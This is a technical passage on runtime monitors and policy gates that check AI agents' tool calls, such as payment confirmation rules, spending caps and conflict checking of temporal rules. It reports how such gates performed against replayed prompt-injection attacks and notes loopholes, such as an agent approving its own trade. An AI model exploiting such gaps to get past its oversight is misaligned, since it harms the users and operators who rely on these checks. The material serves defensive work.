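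The default determines what happens to an unconfirmed payment. With `or: now` in the trigger, the difference would be 0 and every unconfirmed payment would pass. Without any default, `hold` would have no value to return exactly when the agent pays without confirmation. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn, 2026) proves that no program can decide in general whether a specification is free of such errors. The paper's type checker therefore accepts a specification only if it can establish that each access has a value or a default, so it may reject some correct ones.

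An author could also give each instance a 60-minute timer that closes it, but this goes wrong if the user confirms the same payment at 09:00 and again at 09:20. RTLola doesn't create an instance that already exists, so the timer from 09:00 keeps running and closes the instance at 10:00. The gate then refuses a payment at 10:10, although the later confirmation is 50 minutes old.

The rule needs about as much memory here as in a logic monitor, with one entry for each pair confirmed in the past hour. It can take more time because the "eval" and "close" clauses apply to every instance. With 417 open confirmations, an engine that follows the clauses literally tests 834 conditions per event, while an indexed table needs one lookup. A compiler could add such an index.

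For a cap per recipient, `total` takes the parameter x. The "close" clause then needs care, because a new instance starts at 0. In the tutorial, which monitors aircraft near a drone, an instance closes after ten seconds without an update on that aircraft. If a total closed after a period without payments, the agent could get a new budget by waiting. Closing the instances at the end of the day is safer.

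### TeSSLa and streams with their own clocks

Lola expects every input to have a value at every step. Sánchez (2021), in *Synchronous and Asynchronous Stream Runtime Verification*, names TeSSLa, RTLola and Striver as newer systems whose streams can have events at any time. In TeSSLa, which Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues presented in *TeSSLa* (2018), payments can form one stream and confirmations another. If the values of `pay` are the amounts, the running total is

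`total := merge(last(total, pay) + pay, 0)`.

At each payment, `last(total, pay)` gives the total before that payment, and `merge` supplies the initial 0. If all data types have a fixed size, the monitor stores one value for each `last` and each `delay` (TeSSLa's timer).

TeSSLa can express the payment rule with a stream whose value is the set of all confirmed pairs. The set can grow, so memory use is no longer bounded, but the language becomes much more expressive. Convent and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data structures, TeSSLa can define any stream computation whose output depends only on the past and is never retracted, provided it also meets a technical continuity condition.

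Timestamps need more care in TeSSLa than in MFOTL. Two events on one stream can't have the same timestamp, so a log in whole minutes could not include both payments at 10:05. Lena's confirmation and payment at 09:30 are on different streams and may share a timestamp. But `last` returns only values from strictly earlier events, so a gate that used `last` to look up the confirmation would refuse the payment. The log should use the time point as TeSSLa's timestamp and record the clock time as data, or use a finer clock.

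With real clock times, `delay` can report a missing receipt as soon as the deadline passes, without waiting for the next event. For Lena's payment at 09:01, the deadline is 10:01. Each payment that still lacks a receipt needs its own timer, because if every payment reset a single timer, the payment to Omar at 09:12 would erase Lena's deadline.

### Which rules suit which language

Streams are the better choice when a rule depends on a calculation, such as a total, an average or a rate. For example, a rule might require a second approval for any payment that is more than twice the average of the earlier ones. Three equations express this, one each for the sum, the count and the average, and a dashboard can show each value. RTLola can also count the instances of a stream, so a stream with one instance per recipient gives the number of different recipients.

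*Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adds an operator that fits a curve to recent values and predicts a later one. An application could use it to warn the user that the agent is likely to reach its cap within the hour. A gate shouldn't use it to refuse a payment, because the prediction may be wrong.

Quantified logic is more convenient when a rule has to join events through values that nobody knows in advance. Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly over TeSSLa and RTLola for this reason. Take a rule against paying an account if any of its owners is on a blocklist:

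`always ∀x ∀y ∀p (pay(x, y) and once owner(x, p) → not once blocked(p))`.

A logic monitor derives the tables and joins from this formula, whereas in a stream language the author has to design them. If each account has one owner, an instance for x can store p and a second lookup can check p. If an account can have several owners, the author must store a set of them or combine several instances, and handle a new owner who appears after the blocking.

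For some comparisons, a monitor needs to remember only one value per object. Hallé gives the example of an auction in which every bid for an item must exceed the previous bid for it. Joining the bid stream with itself is impossible if the time between two bids has no limit, but a monitor can "freeze" the last price of each item and compare the next bid with it. One value would not be enough for payments, because a payment may match any confirmation that is still open.

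### ContrAgent: propositional rules over stored values

ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, stores values in a session state outside the rule language, and its propositional rules can use them only through tests written in code. `Match(f, k)` is true if argument f equals the value stored under the name k, and `Cnt(T)` is the number of calls to tool T. For example, "at most two transfers" is written `always (Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2)`.

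If a call violates a rule, ContrAgent blocks it and removes it from the monitored trace, so a refused payment doesn't change any counter. After each event, ContrAgent keeps only the part of the formula that later events must still satisfy. The time to check each call therefore doesn't grow with session length, as long as the tests don't search the history.

A rule's author still has to choose the right quantity. One of the paper's examples limits a refund to 42 dollars with the test `Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42`. This test checks only the current call, so two refunds of 42 dollars would pass. A cap on total spending needs a counter that adds up the amounts. Xiao and colleagues' definition allows such totals, but their printed list of tests has none for payment amounts, so the rule's author would have to add one.

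ContrAgent ran as a live gate on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per domain.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure given | 91% | 32% | |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| another model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
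| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%. The rules came from the benchmark's own procedures, which favours this method. On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same rules caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to procedures that their rules didn't cover.

The other three tests used recorded runs:

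- **AgentDojo:** Replaying attacks on 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. It blocked an action if its target came from a tool's output and was neither named by the user nor legitimate for the task. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a gate in real use would not have. Of the attacks that it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call.
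- **R-Judge:** On 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, 97.0% of its alarms were correct and it found 87.0% of the unsafe records.
- **τ²-bench:** Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never without breaking a rule. Most of this came from a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it solved 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains with no violation in any attempt.

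On a laptop, the median check before a call took between 0.10 and 0.59 milliseconds on the three benchmarks with per-call measurements, and 99% of checks on each benchmark took at most 1.4 milliseconds.

### Two open confirmations

With `Match`, a gate can compare a payment with the latest confirmed recipient and amount. This fails when two confirmations are open, as does the *args_confirmed* test. Separate lists of recipients and amounts also fail in that case, but a set of recipient-amount pairs works. Wrong decisions are in bold.

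| Event | Latest values | Separate lists | Set of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm(Lena, 120) | Lena, 120 | {Lena}, {120} | {(Lena, 120)} |
| confirm(Omar, 300) | Omar, 300 | {Lena, Omar}, {120, 300} | {(Lena, 120), (Omar, 300)} |
| pay(Lena, 120) | **refuse** | allow | allow |
| pay(Lena, 300) | refuse | **allow** | refuse |
| pay(Omar, 300) | allow | allow | allow |

Storing two confirmations instead of one would handle this trace correctly but fail when three are open, and any fixed limit fails once more confirmations are open than it allows. Storing the set of pairs is correct for any number of open confirmations, but the set grows as a logic monitor's table does.

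One stored pair is enough if the application never has more than one confirmation open. To ensure this, the application can refuse to show another confirmation screen until the agent has paid or the user has cancelled. If the user needs to approve several payments together, the application can present them as one batch. The batch's canonical text is a single value, so one `Match` test can check it.

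## Checking a set of rules for conflicts before use

A gate can enforce each rule in a set correctly and still refuse every payment. This happens with the payment rule, without its time limit, and the colleague's rule that the user may confirm a payment only after the agent has requested it:

```
always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → once confirm(x, y))
always ∀x ∀y (confirm(x, y) → once pay(x, y))
```

Rules can conflict by requiring each of two events to wait for the other. Past records may not reveal such a conflict, so the rules' author has to look for it without relying on an execution trace.

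### Questions about all possible traces

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. If R stands for all the rules joined by "and", the author's questions become tests of satisfiability.

| Question | Formula to test | If it is satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent ever make a payment? | `R and eventually ∃x ∃y pay(x, y)` | yes, and the trace is an example |
| Do the other rules make rule A redundant? | the other rules `and not A` | no, because some trace breaks only A |
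| Does the new version allow anything that the old one refused? | `new and not old` | yes |

The first formula has to mention a payment, because a trace in which nothing happens obeys most sets of rules.

A redundancy test can expose a missing rule. Suppose one rule bans single payments above 600 euros and another caps the daily total at 500 euros. The trace pay(Omar, −200), pay(Omar, 650) has a total of 450 euros, so it breaks the ban but not the cap. The ban is therefore not redundant, and the trace shows that the set lacks a rule against negative amounts.

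The formulas must also include facts about the log. If one time point can contain several events, a trace with confirm(Lena, 120) and pay(Lena, 120) at the same time point satisfies both rules above, since "once" includes the present. The author has to add that these events never share a time point:

`always not (∃x ∃y confirm(x, y) and ∃x ∃y pay(x, y))`.

Monitoring a formula is much easier than testing whether it is satisfiable, because a monitor evaluates it on one finite trace with finitely many recorded values, whereas a satisfiability test has to cover traces of every length with every choice of values.

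### Why no program can answer them all

The proof that this problem is undecidable uses counter machines, which are simple programs. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or tests whether it is zero, and then leads to another instruction. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it reaches its last instruction.

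Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, turn the runs of a counter machine into traces. Their encoding also works with numbered bills:

| Instruction | Event | Rule for the event |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 | confirm(k) | the user has not confirmed bill k before |
| subtract 1 | pay(k) | the user has confirmed bill k, and the agent has not paid it yet |
| test for zero | close | the agent has paid every bill confirmed so far |

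The counter's value is the number of confirmed bills that are still unpaid. In the trace confirm(1), confirm(2), pay(2), pay(1), close, it goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and then to 0, so the test succeeds. A second set of events represents the second counter. Propositional rules make the events follow the machine's instructions, and one more rule requires each confirmation or payment to be for exactly one bill.

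A trace that obeys all these rules and reaches the last instruction exists exactly when the counter machine reaches that instruction. A program that could check every set of rules for conflicts could therefore decide, for every counter machine, whether it reaches its last instruction, which is impossible.

The rules in the table are ordinary ones for an agent that pays bills, but not every set containing them is hard to check. The proof is short for the two rules that require confirm(x, y) and pay(x, y) to each come after the other, because whichever comes first in a trace breaks its rule.

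### Finite traces and small domains

Checking for conflicts is easier because agent sessions end. Suppose each event has one argument, and the rules only test whether arguments are equal. Then two traces differ only if their kinds of event differ or if different events share values. With two kinds of event, there are 1,664 different traces of five events and about 119 million of ten. A program can check every trace in order of length until it finds one that satisfies all the rules. It will find such a trace if one exists, but may search forever if the rules conflict.

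For infinite traces, even this one-sided search does not work in general. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2024) note in *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics (extended version)* that satisfiability of first-order temporal logic is not recursively enumerable, so no program can confirm every satisfiable formula.

A checker designed for infinite traces can also give the wrong answer for sessions that end. Suppose every payment requires a later receipt, and every receipt requires a later payment. An infinite trace can satisfy both rules by alternating between the two forever, but no finite trace that contains a payment can. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) uses a similar formula to show this difference.

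Checking rules for conflicts becomes decidable when the set of values is fixed and finite. A program can replace "for every" with a list of cases joined by "and", and "for some" with a list joined by "or", then pass the resulting LTL formula to an ordinary checker. With n values, k nested quantifiers can produce nᵏ copies of the formula inside them. The result holds only for the chosen values. For example, if one rule permits at most one payment to each recipient and another requires three payments, the rules conflict with two recipients but not with three.

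For many sets of rules, the check needs only one recipient and one amount in the domain. Suppose the rules use only "for every" when all quantifiers are moved to the front, and their author wants to know whether the agent can ever pay. If some trace that obeys the rules contains pay(x, y), the author can delete all events with other recipients or amounts and leave empty time points in their place. The rules still hold for x and y because their truth for this pair depends only on events about x, y or neither. If the rules name specific values, the domain must include those too.

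The two rules that each require the other's call to come first meet this condition, so they reduce to `always (pay → once confirm)` and `always (confirm → once pay)`. An LTL checker can then prove that together they block every payment, for traces of any length and for all recipients and amounts.

This method fails if a rule requires something to exist. For example, if every payment needs some manager's approval, deleting events about other people could remove that approval. The counter machine's rules also require something to exist, because after certain instructions the agent must pay some bill next.

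### Three decidable fragments

Satisfiability is decidable in several restricted logics. Three of them can each express all but one part of the counter-machine encoding. The table is for finite traces.

| Fragment | What it cannot require | Cost of the test | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| monodic, with two variables or only one-argument predicates, and without equality | that each event concerns exactly one bill | exponential memory | fits if the pair is one value |
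| freeze logic with one register and only future operators | that a payment has an earlier confirmation | not primitive recursive | does not fit |
| two-variable logic on data words | that every confirmed bill is paid before closing | not primitive recursive | fits if the pair is one value |

A problem that is not primitive recursive is far harder than an exponential one, because its worst-case running time eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

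**Monodic formulas.** Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev introduced the monodic fragments of first-order temporal logic in 2000. A formula is monodic if every subformula that starts with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The payment rule fails this condition because `once confirm(x, y)` has two free variables.

Treating recipient and amount as a single value b repairs the rule:

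`always ∀b (pay(b) → once confirm(b))`.

Being monodic is not enough for decidability, because the first-order part can be undecidable by itself. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* lists three suitable restrictions on that part: two variables, only one-argument predicates, or guarded quantifiers, which range only over values that occur together in some relation. Artale and colleagues prove that satisfiability is ExpSpace-complete for the first two, on both finite and infinite traces. Checking it therefore needs at most exponential memory, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case, even for formulas with one variable and only one-argument predicates.

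If the author limits the trace to k time points, the problem becomes NExpTime-complete, so a nondeterministic program can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. Without a limit, the shortest suitable trace may be very long, and Artale and colleagues' upper bound on its length is double exponential in the size of the formula. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 18 quintillion at n = 6, so trying every length up to the bound is impractical.

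The repair stops working when another rule needs the recipient alone. Suppose the user may confirm payments only to recipients whom the finance team has reviewed, but the agent may not pay reviewed recipients, because the finance team pays them itself. With the payment rule, these two rules make every payment impossible. To express them, the author needs a relation recipient(b, x) that connects the pair b with its recipient x:

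```
always ∀b ∀x (confirm(b) and recipient(b, x) → once reviewed(x))
always ∀b ∀x (pay(b) and recipient(b, x) → not once reviewed(x))
```

Both formulas are monodic, but they allow b to belong to Lena when the user confirms it and to Omar when the agent pays it. The test therefore finds a trace and misses the conflict. The missing condition is that a pair's recipient never changes:

`always ∀b ∀x (recipient(b, x) → always recipient(b, x))`.

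Here the inner "always" has two free variables, so the set is no longer monodic. When a set is not monodic, a conflict that the test reports is still real, but a trace it finds may be impossible. For these rules, the author can keep x and y separate and run the test with one recipient and one amount, which proves the conflict.

The one-register logic of Demri and Lazić describes data words, which are traces where each event has a name and exactly one value. A freeze operator stores the current value in the register, and a later part of the formula can test only whether another event's value equals the stored one. For example, the rule "every payment has a later receipt for the same bill" stores the bill's number at the payment and requires a later receipt with the same number.

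Satisfiability on finite traces is decidable for the logic with one register and only future operators. The payment rule refers to earlier events, so it doesn't fit this logic as written. It can't be rewritten to fit either, because the counter machine's other rules all fit, and adding the payment rule would make the problem undecidable. Without the payment rule, the agent can "subtract" by paying a bill that nobody confirmed, which leaves the number of open bills unchanged. The machine's counters can then be too high, and Demri and Lazić show that the problem is decidable for machines with this error.

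| Logic | Finite traces | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|
| one register, future operators | decidable | undecidable, but a program can confirm every conflict |
| the same with "once" or a second register | undecidable, but a program can confirm every compatible set | undecidable, and a program can do neither |

**Two variables.** Bojańczyk and co-authors (2006), whose results Demri and Lazić report, use variables for positions in a data word instead of values. The relation p ~ q means that the events at positions p and q have the same value. If the pair of recipient and amount is that value, the payment rule needs only two variables:

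`∀p (pay(p) → ∃q (q < p and confirm(q) and p ~ q))`.

Satisfiability is decidable with two variables, on finite and infinite traces, but undecidable with three. The closing rule needs three positions: the confirmation, the payment and the closing between them. A rule about revocable consent, in its usual form, also compares three positions, because the user must not have revoked consent between the confirmation and the payment.

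On finite traces, the two-variable problem is about as hard as reachability in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent systems. The complexity of reachability was unknown when Demri and Lazić wrote their paper. In 2021, Czerwiński and Orlikowski, and separately Leroux, proved that reachability is not primitive recursive.

None of these three logics has a clock, so the author has to drop the one-hour limit from the payment rule before the test. Because this only weakens the rule, any conflict the test finds is real. However, the test will miss conflicts that depend on the limit.

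### Equality and past operators

Equality is harmless in a monitor but can make a monodic formula undecidable. The requirement that a confirmation concern only one bill is

`always ∀k ∀m (confirm(k) and confirm(m) → k = m)`.

This formula is monodic because the part under "always" has no free variables. The other rules of the counter machine need only one variable under each temporal operator, so this formula completes the encoding. Without it, one "add 1" instruction could confirm several bills, and the counter would be wrong. Rules that require two different approvers also use equality, since they contain `not a = b`.

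Even where monodic logic is undecidable, a prover can confirm every real conflict as long as the formulas contain no equality or function symbols. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* states that adding either generally makes this impossible, and *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) reports the same for equality. However, *Monodic temporal resolution* cites a proof that the "packed" monodic fragment, a relative of the guarded one, remains decidable with equality.

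Past operators do not cause this problem in monodic logic. For example, a new predicate, confirmed(b), can replace `once confirm(b)`. At the first time point, confirmed(b) holds exactly if confirm(b) does. After that, it holds if it held at the previous time point or confirm(b) occurs now. These conditions have only one free variable. Geatti and colleagues give a simpler decidability proof on finite traces for a logic that includes "previous" and "since" directly.

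TeMP is a prover for monodic formulas, but *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* describes the approach as difficult to use for larger applications because of its complexity, even when all predicates have one argument.

### Amounts and running totals

To analyse a spending cap, a program has to reason about numbers. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, replace LTL's propositions with first-order formulas over a theory such as linear arithmetic. Their logic can compare values at neighbouring time points, so an author can define a running total with

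`next total = total + next amount`.

Arithmetic also easily leads to undecidability. Two account balances that events can raise, lower and compare with zero already behave like a two-counter machine.

Satisfiability in this logic is semi-decidable if the underlying theory is decidable, as linear arithmetic is. The paper's method builds a tree of possible traces, tests the branches with an SMT solver, and finds a suitable trace if one exists. The paper implements the method in BLACK, a satisfiability checker, and argues that solving the satisfiable cases is a worthwhile compromise.

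A conflict is harder to prove. Suppose the total may never exceed 500 euros, amounts cannot be negative, and the agent must pay a deposit of 600 euros before it pays anyone else. A search can show that no trace of three or four events follows these rules and includes a payment to Lena, but only trying longer traces never proves this for all lengths.

*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that closes more branches of the tree. With this rule, the search always ends for formulas with "finite memory", which roughly means that only finitely many different summaries of the past matter. A cap of 500 euros, counted in whole cents, is a good candidate because it permits only 50,001 totals.

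### What Cedar can check and Dogwood cannot

Cedar avoids most of these difficulties because each decision depends on a single request. Its analysis tool translates policies into formulas about one request, with no trace of unknown length. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of what the tool finds:

- A permit rule requires a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier, so it never allows anything.
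- A permit rule accepts order quantities of at least 100 or below 100, so it allows every order.
- One rule permits Gold customers' refunds below 100 dollars, but another forbids their refunds below 500, so the permit has no effect.

It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, adding a condition to an exception looks stricter but allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. The tool reports the new version as "more permissive". AgentCore analyses the whole set when someone attaches policies to a gateway. If it finds an error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

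This analysis does not cover Dogwood's temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, AWS gives this as the reason it created a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

If a transfer requires an account lookup but nobody has written a permit for the lookup, Cedar's analysis can't detect the omission. Cedar receives only the result of the temporal condition, and the transfer's permit would work if that condition were true.

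### Bounded search and propositional abstraction

Without a complete analysis, an author can still search for short traces or simplify the rules. The methods differ in what their results prove.

| Method | If it finds a trace | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| decision procedure for a fragment | the rules are compatible | the rules conflict |
| search up to k events | the rules are compatible | no suitable trace has k events or fewer |
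| fixed set of values, traces of any length | the rules are compatible, if they are domain-independent | no suitable trace uses only these values |
| temporal conditions as unknown yes-or-no fields | the rules may still conflict | the rules conflict |

For a bounded search, the author chooses a maximum length k and gives the solver four unknowns for each event i: its name, recipient xᵢ, amount yᵢ and clock time tᵢ. The payment rule then becomes this constraint for every i:

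> If event i is a payment, some earlier event j is a confirmation with xⱼ = xᵢ, yⱼ = yᵢ and tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ 60.

The solver also needs the constraints that clock times never decrease and that at least one event is a payment. With 100 events, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. For the payment rule alone, the solver finds no valid one-event trace, but it finds a two-event trace containing a confirmation and a matching payment, with invented values. With the colleague's rule added, it finds no valid trace of up to ten events. A longer one could still exist, but if the rule's author expects a payment to take two events, the failed search suggests a conflict.

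The same search can reveal that the lookup permit is missing if the constraints include the rule that a tool responds only to a permitted request. It also works for spending caps, because solvers can add amounts.

Propositional abstraction removes the data from the rules. For Dogwood, a rule author could replace each temporal condition with an unknown yes-or-no field and run Cedar's open-source analysis tool on the result. If no combination of values allows a transfer, the rules really do conflict. The conflict check by Xiao and colleagues also ignores the data and works on propositions.

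Unknown fields can hide a conflict because the analysis treats them as independent. Suppose a permit rule for transfers requires an approval within the past hour, and a faulty forbid rule blocks transfers whenever there was an approval within the past 24 hours. Together, the rules block every transfer. But the analysis can set the one-hour field to true and the 24-hour field to false, and conclude that some transfers are possible. It detects the conflict once the rule author adds the fact that an approval from the past hour is also from the past 24 hours.

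Simply deleting the arguments is riskier, because it can create false conflicts. Consider a ban on paying blocked recipients, and a rule that the system must load its blocklist before any payment:

```
always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → not once block(x))
always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → once ∃z block(z))
```

The agent can obey both rules by paying Lena after the system has blocked somebody else. Without arguments, the rules become `pay → not once block` and `pay → once block`, which together rule out every payment. Deleting the argument under "not" turns a ban on paying a blocked recipient into a ban on paying anyone after any block. An independent yes-or-no field for "x is blocked" avoids this mistake.

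## Testing rules on recorded agent traces

A conflict check can prove that a set of rules blocks every payment, but not that a rule expresses what its author meant. To test that, the author has to decide which verdict particular traces should get and compare those verdicts with the monitor's.

### A test procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each rule, write the shortest trace that it should allow and the shortest that it should refuse.
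2. Change one argument, the order of two events or one clock time, and write down the expected decision before running the monitor.
3. Run the same traces through a second monitor that somebody else wrote.
4. Replay real traces and record the decisions without blocking anything.

For the payment rule with its one-hour limit, the small traces are:

| Trace | What changed | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
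| 09:00 confirm(Lena, 120), 09:01 pay(Lena, 120) | | allow |
| 09:01 pay(Lena, 120) | no confirmation | refuse |
| 09:00 confirm(Omar, 120), 09:01 pay(Lena, 120) | recipient | refuse |
| 09:00 confirm(Lena, 120), 09:01 pay(Lena, 121) | amount | refuse |
| 09:00 pay(Lena, 120), 09:01 confirm(Lena, 120) | order | refuse |
| 09:00 confirm(Lena, 120), 10:00 pay(Lena, 120) | time | allow |
| 09:00 confirm(Lena, 120), 10:01 pay(Lena, 120) | time | refuse |

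The formula that accepts any recent confirmation fails the test with Omar. But the formula that allowed the 900-euro payment to Ana passes all seven tests, because it goes wrong only when two confirmations are open. The author should add a trace with confirm(Ana, 50) and confirm(Ben, 900), followed by pay(Ana, 900) in one version and pay(Ana, 50) in another. The gate should refuse the 900 euros and allow the 50. The second version also catches a gate that stores only the latest confirmation, because that gate would refuse the 50 euros.

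Testing a rule that counts or adds requires a trace with identical events. Suppose an agent makes three payments of 250 euros to Omar under a cap of 500 euros. The gate should refuse the third, but a sum that leaves out the time point counts the three payments as one and allows them all. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rate limit with three commands to one device, actuate(7, 1), actuate(7, 2) and actuate(7, 3). Their formula counts distinct second arguments. If that argument is a setting and not a serial number, the formula would count three identical commands as one, and their test can't reveal this error because its second arguments all differ.

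The rule's author can check the test traces by introducing an error into the rule, for instance by changing `[0,60]` to `[0,61]` or leaving out the amount. If every decision still matches the expected one, the tests lack a trace that would expose the error.

A program can generate many such variants. Kekatos and colleagues applied six kinds of change, such as moving an approval across the time limit or inserting an irrelevant event, and MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 cases. Because they wrote the traces for the same rules that MonPoly checked, this result confirms that the monitor evaluates the formulas correctly but provides no evidence that the rules catch attacks.

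The monitors that agreed on the 347 violations in STAC all read the same converted log, so comparing their results can't reveal a mistake in the conversion.

For the last step, AWS's gateway has a LOG_ONLY mode, which the operator can set for one rule or for the whole policy engine. AWS advises against switching rules that already protect a live system to this mode, because they would stop blocking tool calls.

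Counting how often each part of a rule was true during a replay helps in interpreting the result. If the traces contain no refunds, the replay hasn't tested a refund rule, even if it found no violations. If the monitor reports every payment as unconfirmed, the log probably doesn't record confirmations.

### Seven rules for a portfolio agent

AWS's tutorial on temporal policies uses a private-banking agent that looks up clients, fetches prices and trades. It gives seven requirements, a rule for each, and tables of expected decisions, so readers can use it to try the procedure. The rules discussed here come from the copy on HKU SPACE's AI Hub, which may differ from AWS's own version.

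| Requirement | Rule in the copy | Trace that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| profile, then portfolio, before any trade | orders the calls before rebalancing, and doesn't mention trades | a trade with no earlier calls |
| the trade uses a portfolio that the profile lookup returned | compares profile identifiers | same profile, another portfolio |
| a price at most 1 minute old | at most 30 seconds old, for any security | a trade 45 seconds after the lookup |
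| at most $60,000 of trades per session | adds up the cost field of price lookups | trades worth $67,000 |
| approval for trades over $25,000 | approval from exactly $25,000 | a trade of $25,000 |
| no sale at a loss after buying the same security | as required, but the table tests a purchase after a sale | a purchase, then a sale at a loss |
| no trades after 15 minutes without the advisor | trades only after 15 minutes without the advisor | a trade 3 minutes after contact |

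In AWS's table for the portfolio rule, a trade in portfolio port-8821 should pass and one in port-3347 should fail, because the lookup returned only port-8821. The rule doesn't refer to the portfolio, so it makes the same decision on both trades. A corrected rule has to check whether the trade's portfolio is in the list that the lookup returned, since a client can have several portfolios.

With shortened names, the rule about the absent advisor is

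```
permit (execute_trade, rebalance_portfolio)
unless temporal { formerly within 15m interact_advisor::response };
```

Here "unless" withdraws the permission if the advisor was in contact during the past 15 minutes. The rule therefore permits a trade 20 minutes after the last contact but not three minutes after it, which is the reverse of AWS's table. Replacing `permit` with `forbid` would give the intended rule.

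The price rule shows why tests should use times close to the limit. AWS's table includes tests at 4 seconds and 2 minutes, which give the same decisions whether the limit is 30 seconds or one minute. Changing only the stock argument would also reveal that the rule lets a price for stock A permit a trade in stock B.

The approval rule has a fault that changing the amount or time would not reveal. It accepts a completed call to approve_trade whose *input* has the status "approved". The caller supplies the inputs, so an agent with access to that tool could approve its own trade. The share-sale rule in AWS's documentation checks the tool's output instead.

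Rules that pass individually can also fail when combined. Five of the seven rules permit trades, and the approval rule permits any trade below $25,000 with no other conditions. If all seven rules are active, the agent can make a $15,000 trade in a new session without looking up the client or a price. Each trace should be tested once against its own rule and once against the whole set.

The tool names in the rules need checking before testing, because a rule that names a tool the gateway doesn't have will never match. Only the sequencing rule puts the gateway target's name before the tool's name, as the AWS documentation does.

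### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from three public collections instead of running agents themselves. They wrote five general rules in MFOTL, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, turning off protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its configuration. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

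| Collection | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, 70.1% | 36 of 123, 29.3% (22.0–37.8) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 attack chains, 71.8% (67.7–75.7) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301, 23.6% | 44 of 270, 16.3% |

These results depend very little on temporal logic. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true and each rule fired on every action it covered. A list of risky tools would have given the same result. On R-Judge, the rules missed most unsafe cases because the harm was in the text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak.

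Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of task. In banking, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because the agent's job there is to pay people. In travel, they caught 16.5% of successful attacks and fired on 11.1% of harmless runs. Detection also varied by model, from 48.4% to 91.7% across 22 models.

A gate must also fire in time to block the harmful call. In 52.4% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call ahead. In another 17.7%, it fired at that call. Nobody knows what the agent would have done after a refusal, so these figures show when a gate could have intervened, not how many attacks it would have stopped.

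### Binding the rule to a payee

The rule against payments to unknown payees was more precise than the rule against all payments. Narrowing the e-mail rule in a similar way, to flag only addresses missing from earlier directory data, also helped.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any payment | 79.2% (75.7–82.3) | 11 of 25, 44.0% (26.7–62.9) |
| payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1–73.6) | 6 of 25, 24.0% (11.5–43.4) |
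| any export | 42.5% (38.3–46.8) | 7 of 46, 15.2% (7.6–28.2) |
| e-mail to an unknown address | 39.2% (35.1–43.5) | 5 of 46, 10.9% (4.7–23.0) |

The payment rows cover 576 successful attacks in banking, and the other rows cover 518 in office tasks. The intervals in the last column overlap because there are so few harmless runs.

In the larger pool of 700 harmless banking runs, from 28 sets of recordings, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms and added none. Kekatos and colleagues report p = 5.3 × 10⁻²³ for this difference, but the p-value means little. The test assumes that alarms are as likely to be added as removed, but the narrower rule can't add any because it can fire only where the broad one does. The pooled runs also appear to repeat much the same tasks with different models.

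A more informative test is whether the added condition removes a larger share of false alarms than of correct ones. In GPT-4o's banking runs, it removed 5 of 11 false alarms (45%) and 53 of 456 correct ones (12%). This is a real improvement, but the sample is very small. False alarms also fell elsewhere, for 20 of 22 models, with a median drop of 8 percentage points.

A rule is only as trustworthy as the source of the values it reads, so the tests should include a trace in which an attacker supplied one of those values.

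### Errors in classifying tools

For the replay, Kekatos and colleagues needed a table of which tools delete, pay or approve. They filled it by searching tool names for words such as "delete" and "confirm". One search term, "ack", was meant to find acknowledgements but also matched "slack", so 595 calls that added or removed a Slack user counted as approvals. Each of these calls suppressed all later alarms in its run. After the correction, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. Another term, "transaction", had caused the harmless lookup get_most_recent_transactions to be classified as a payment.

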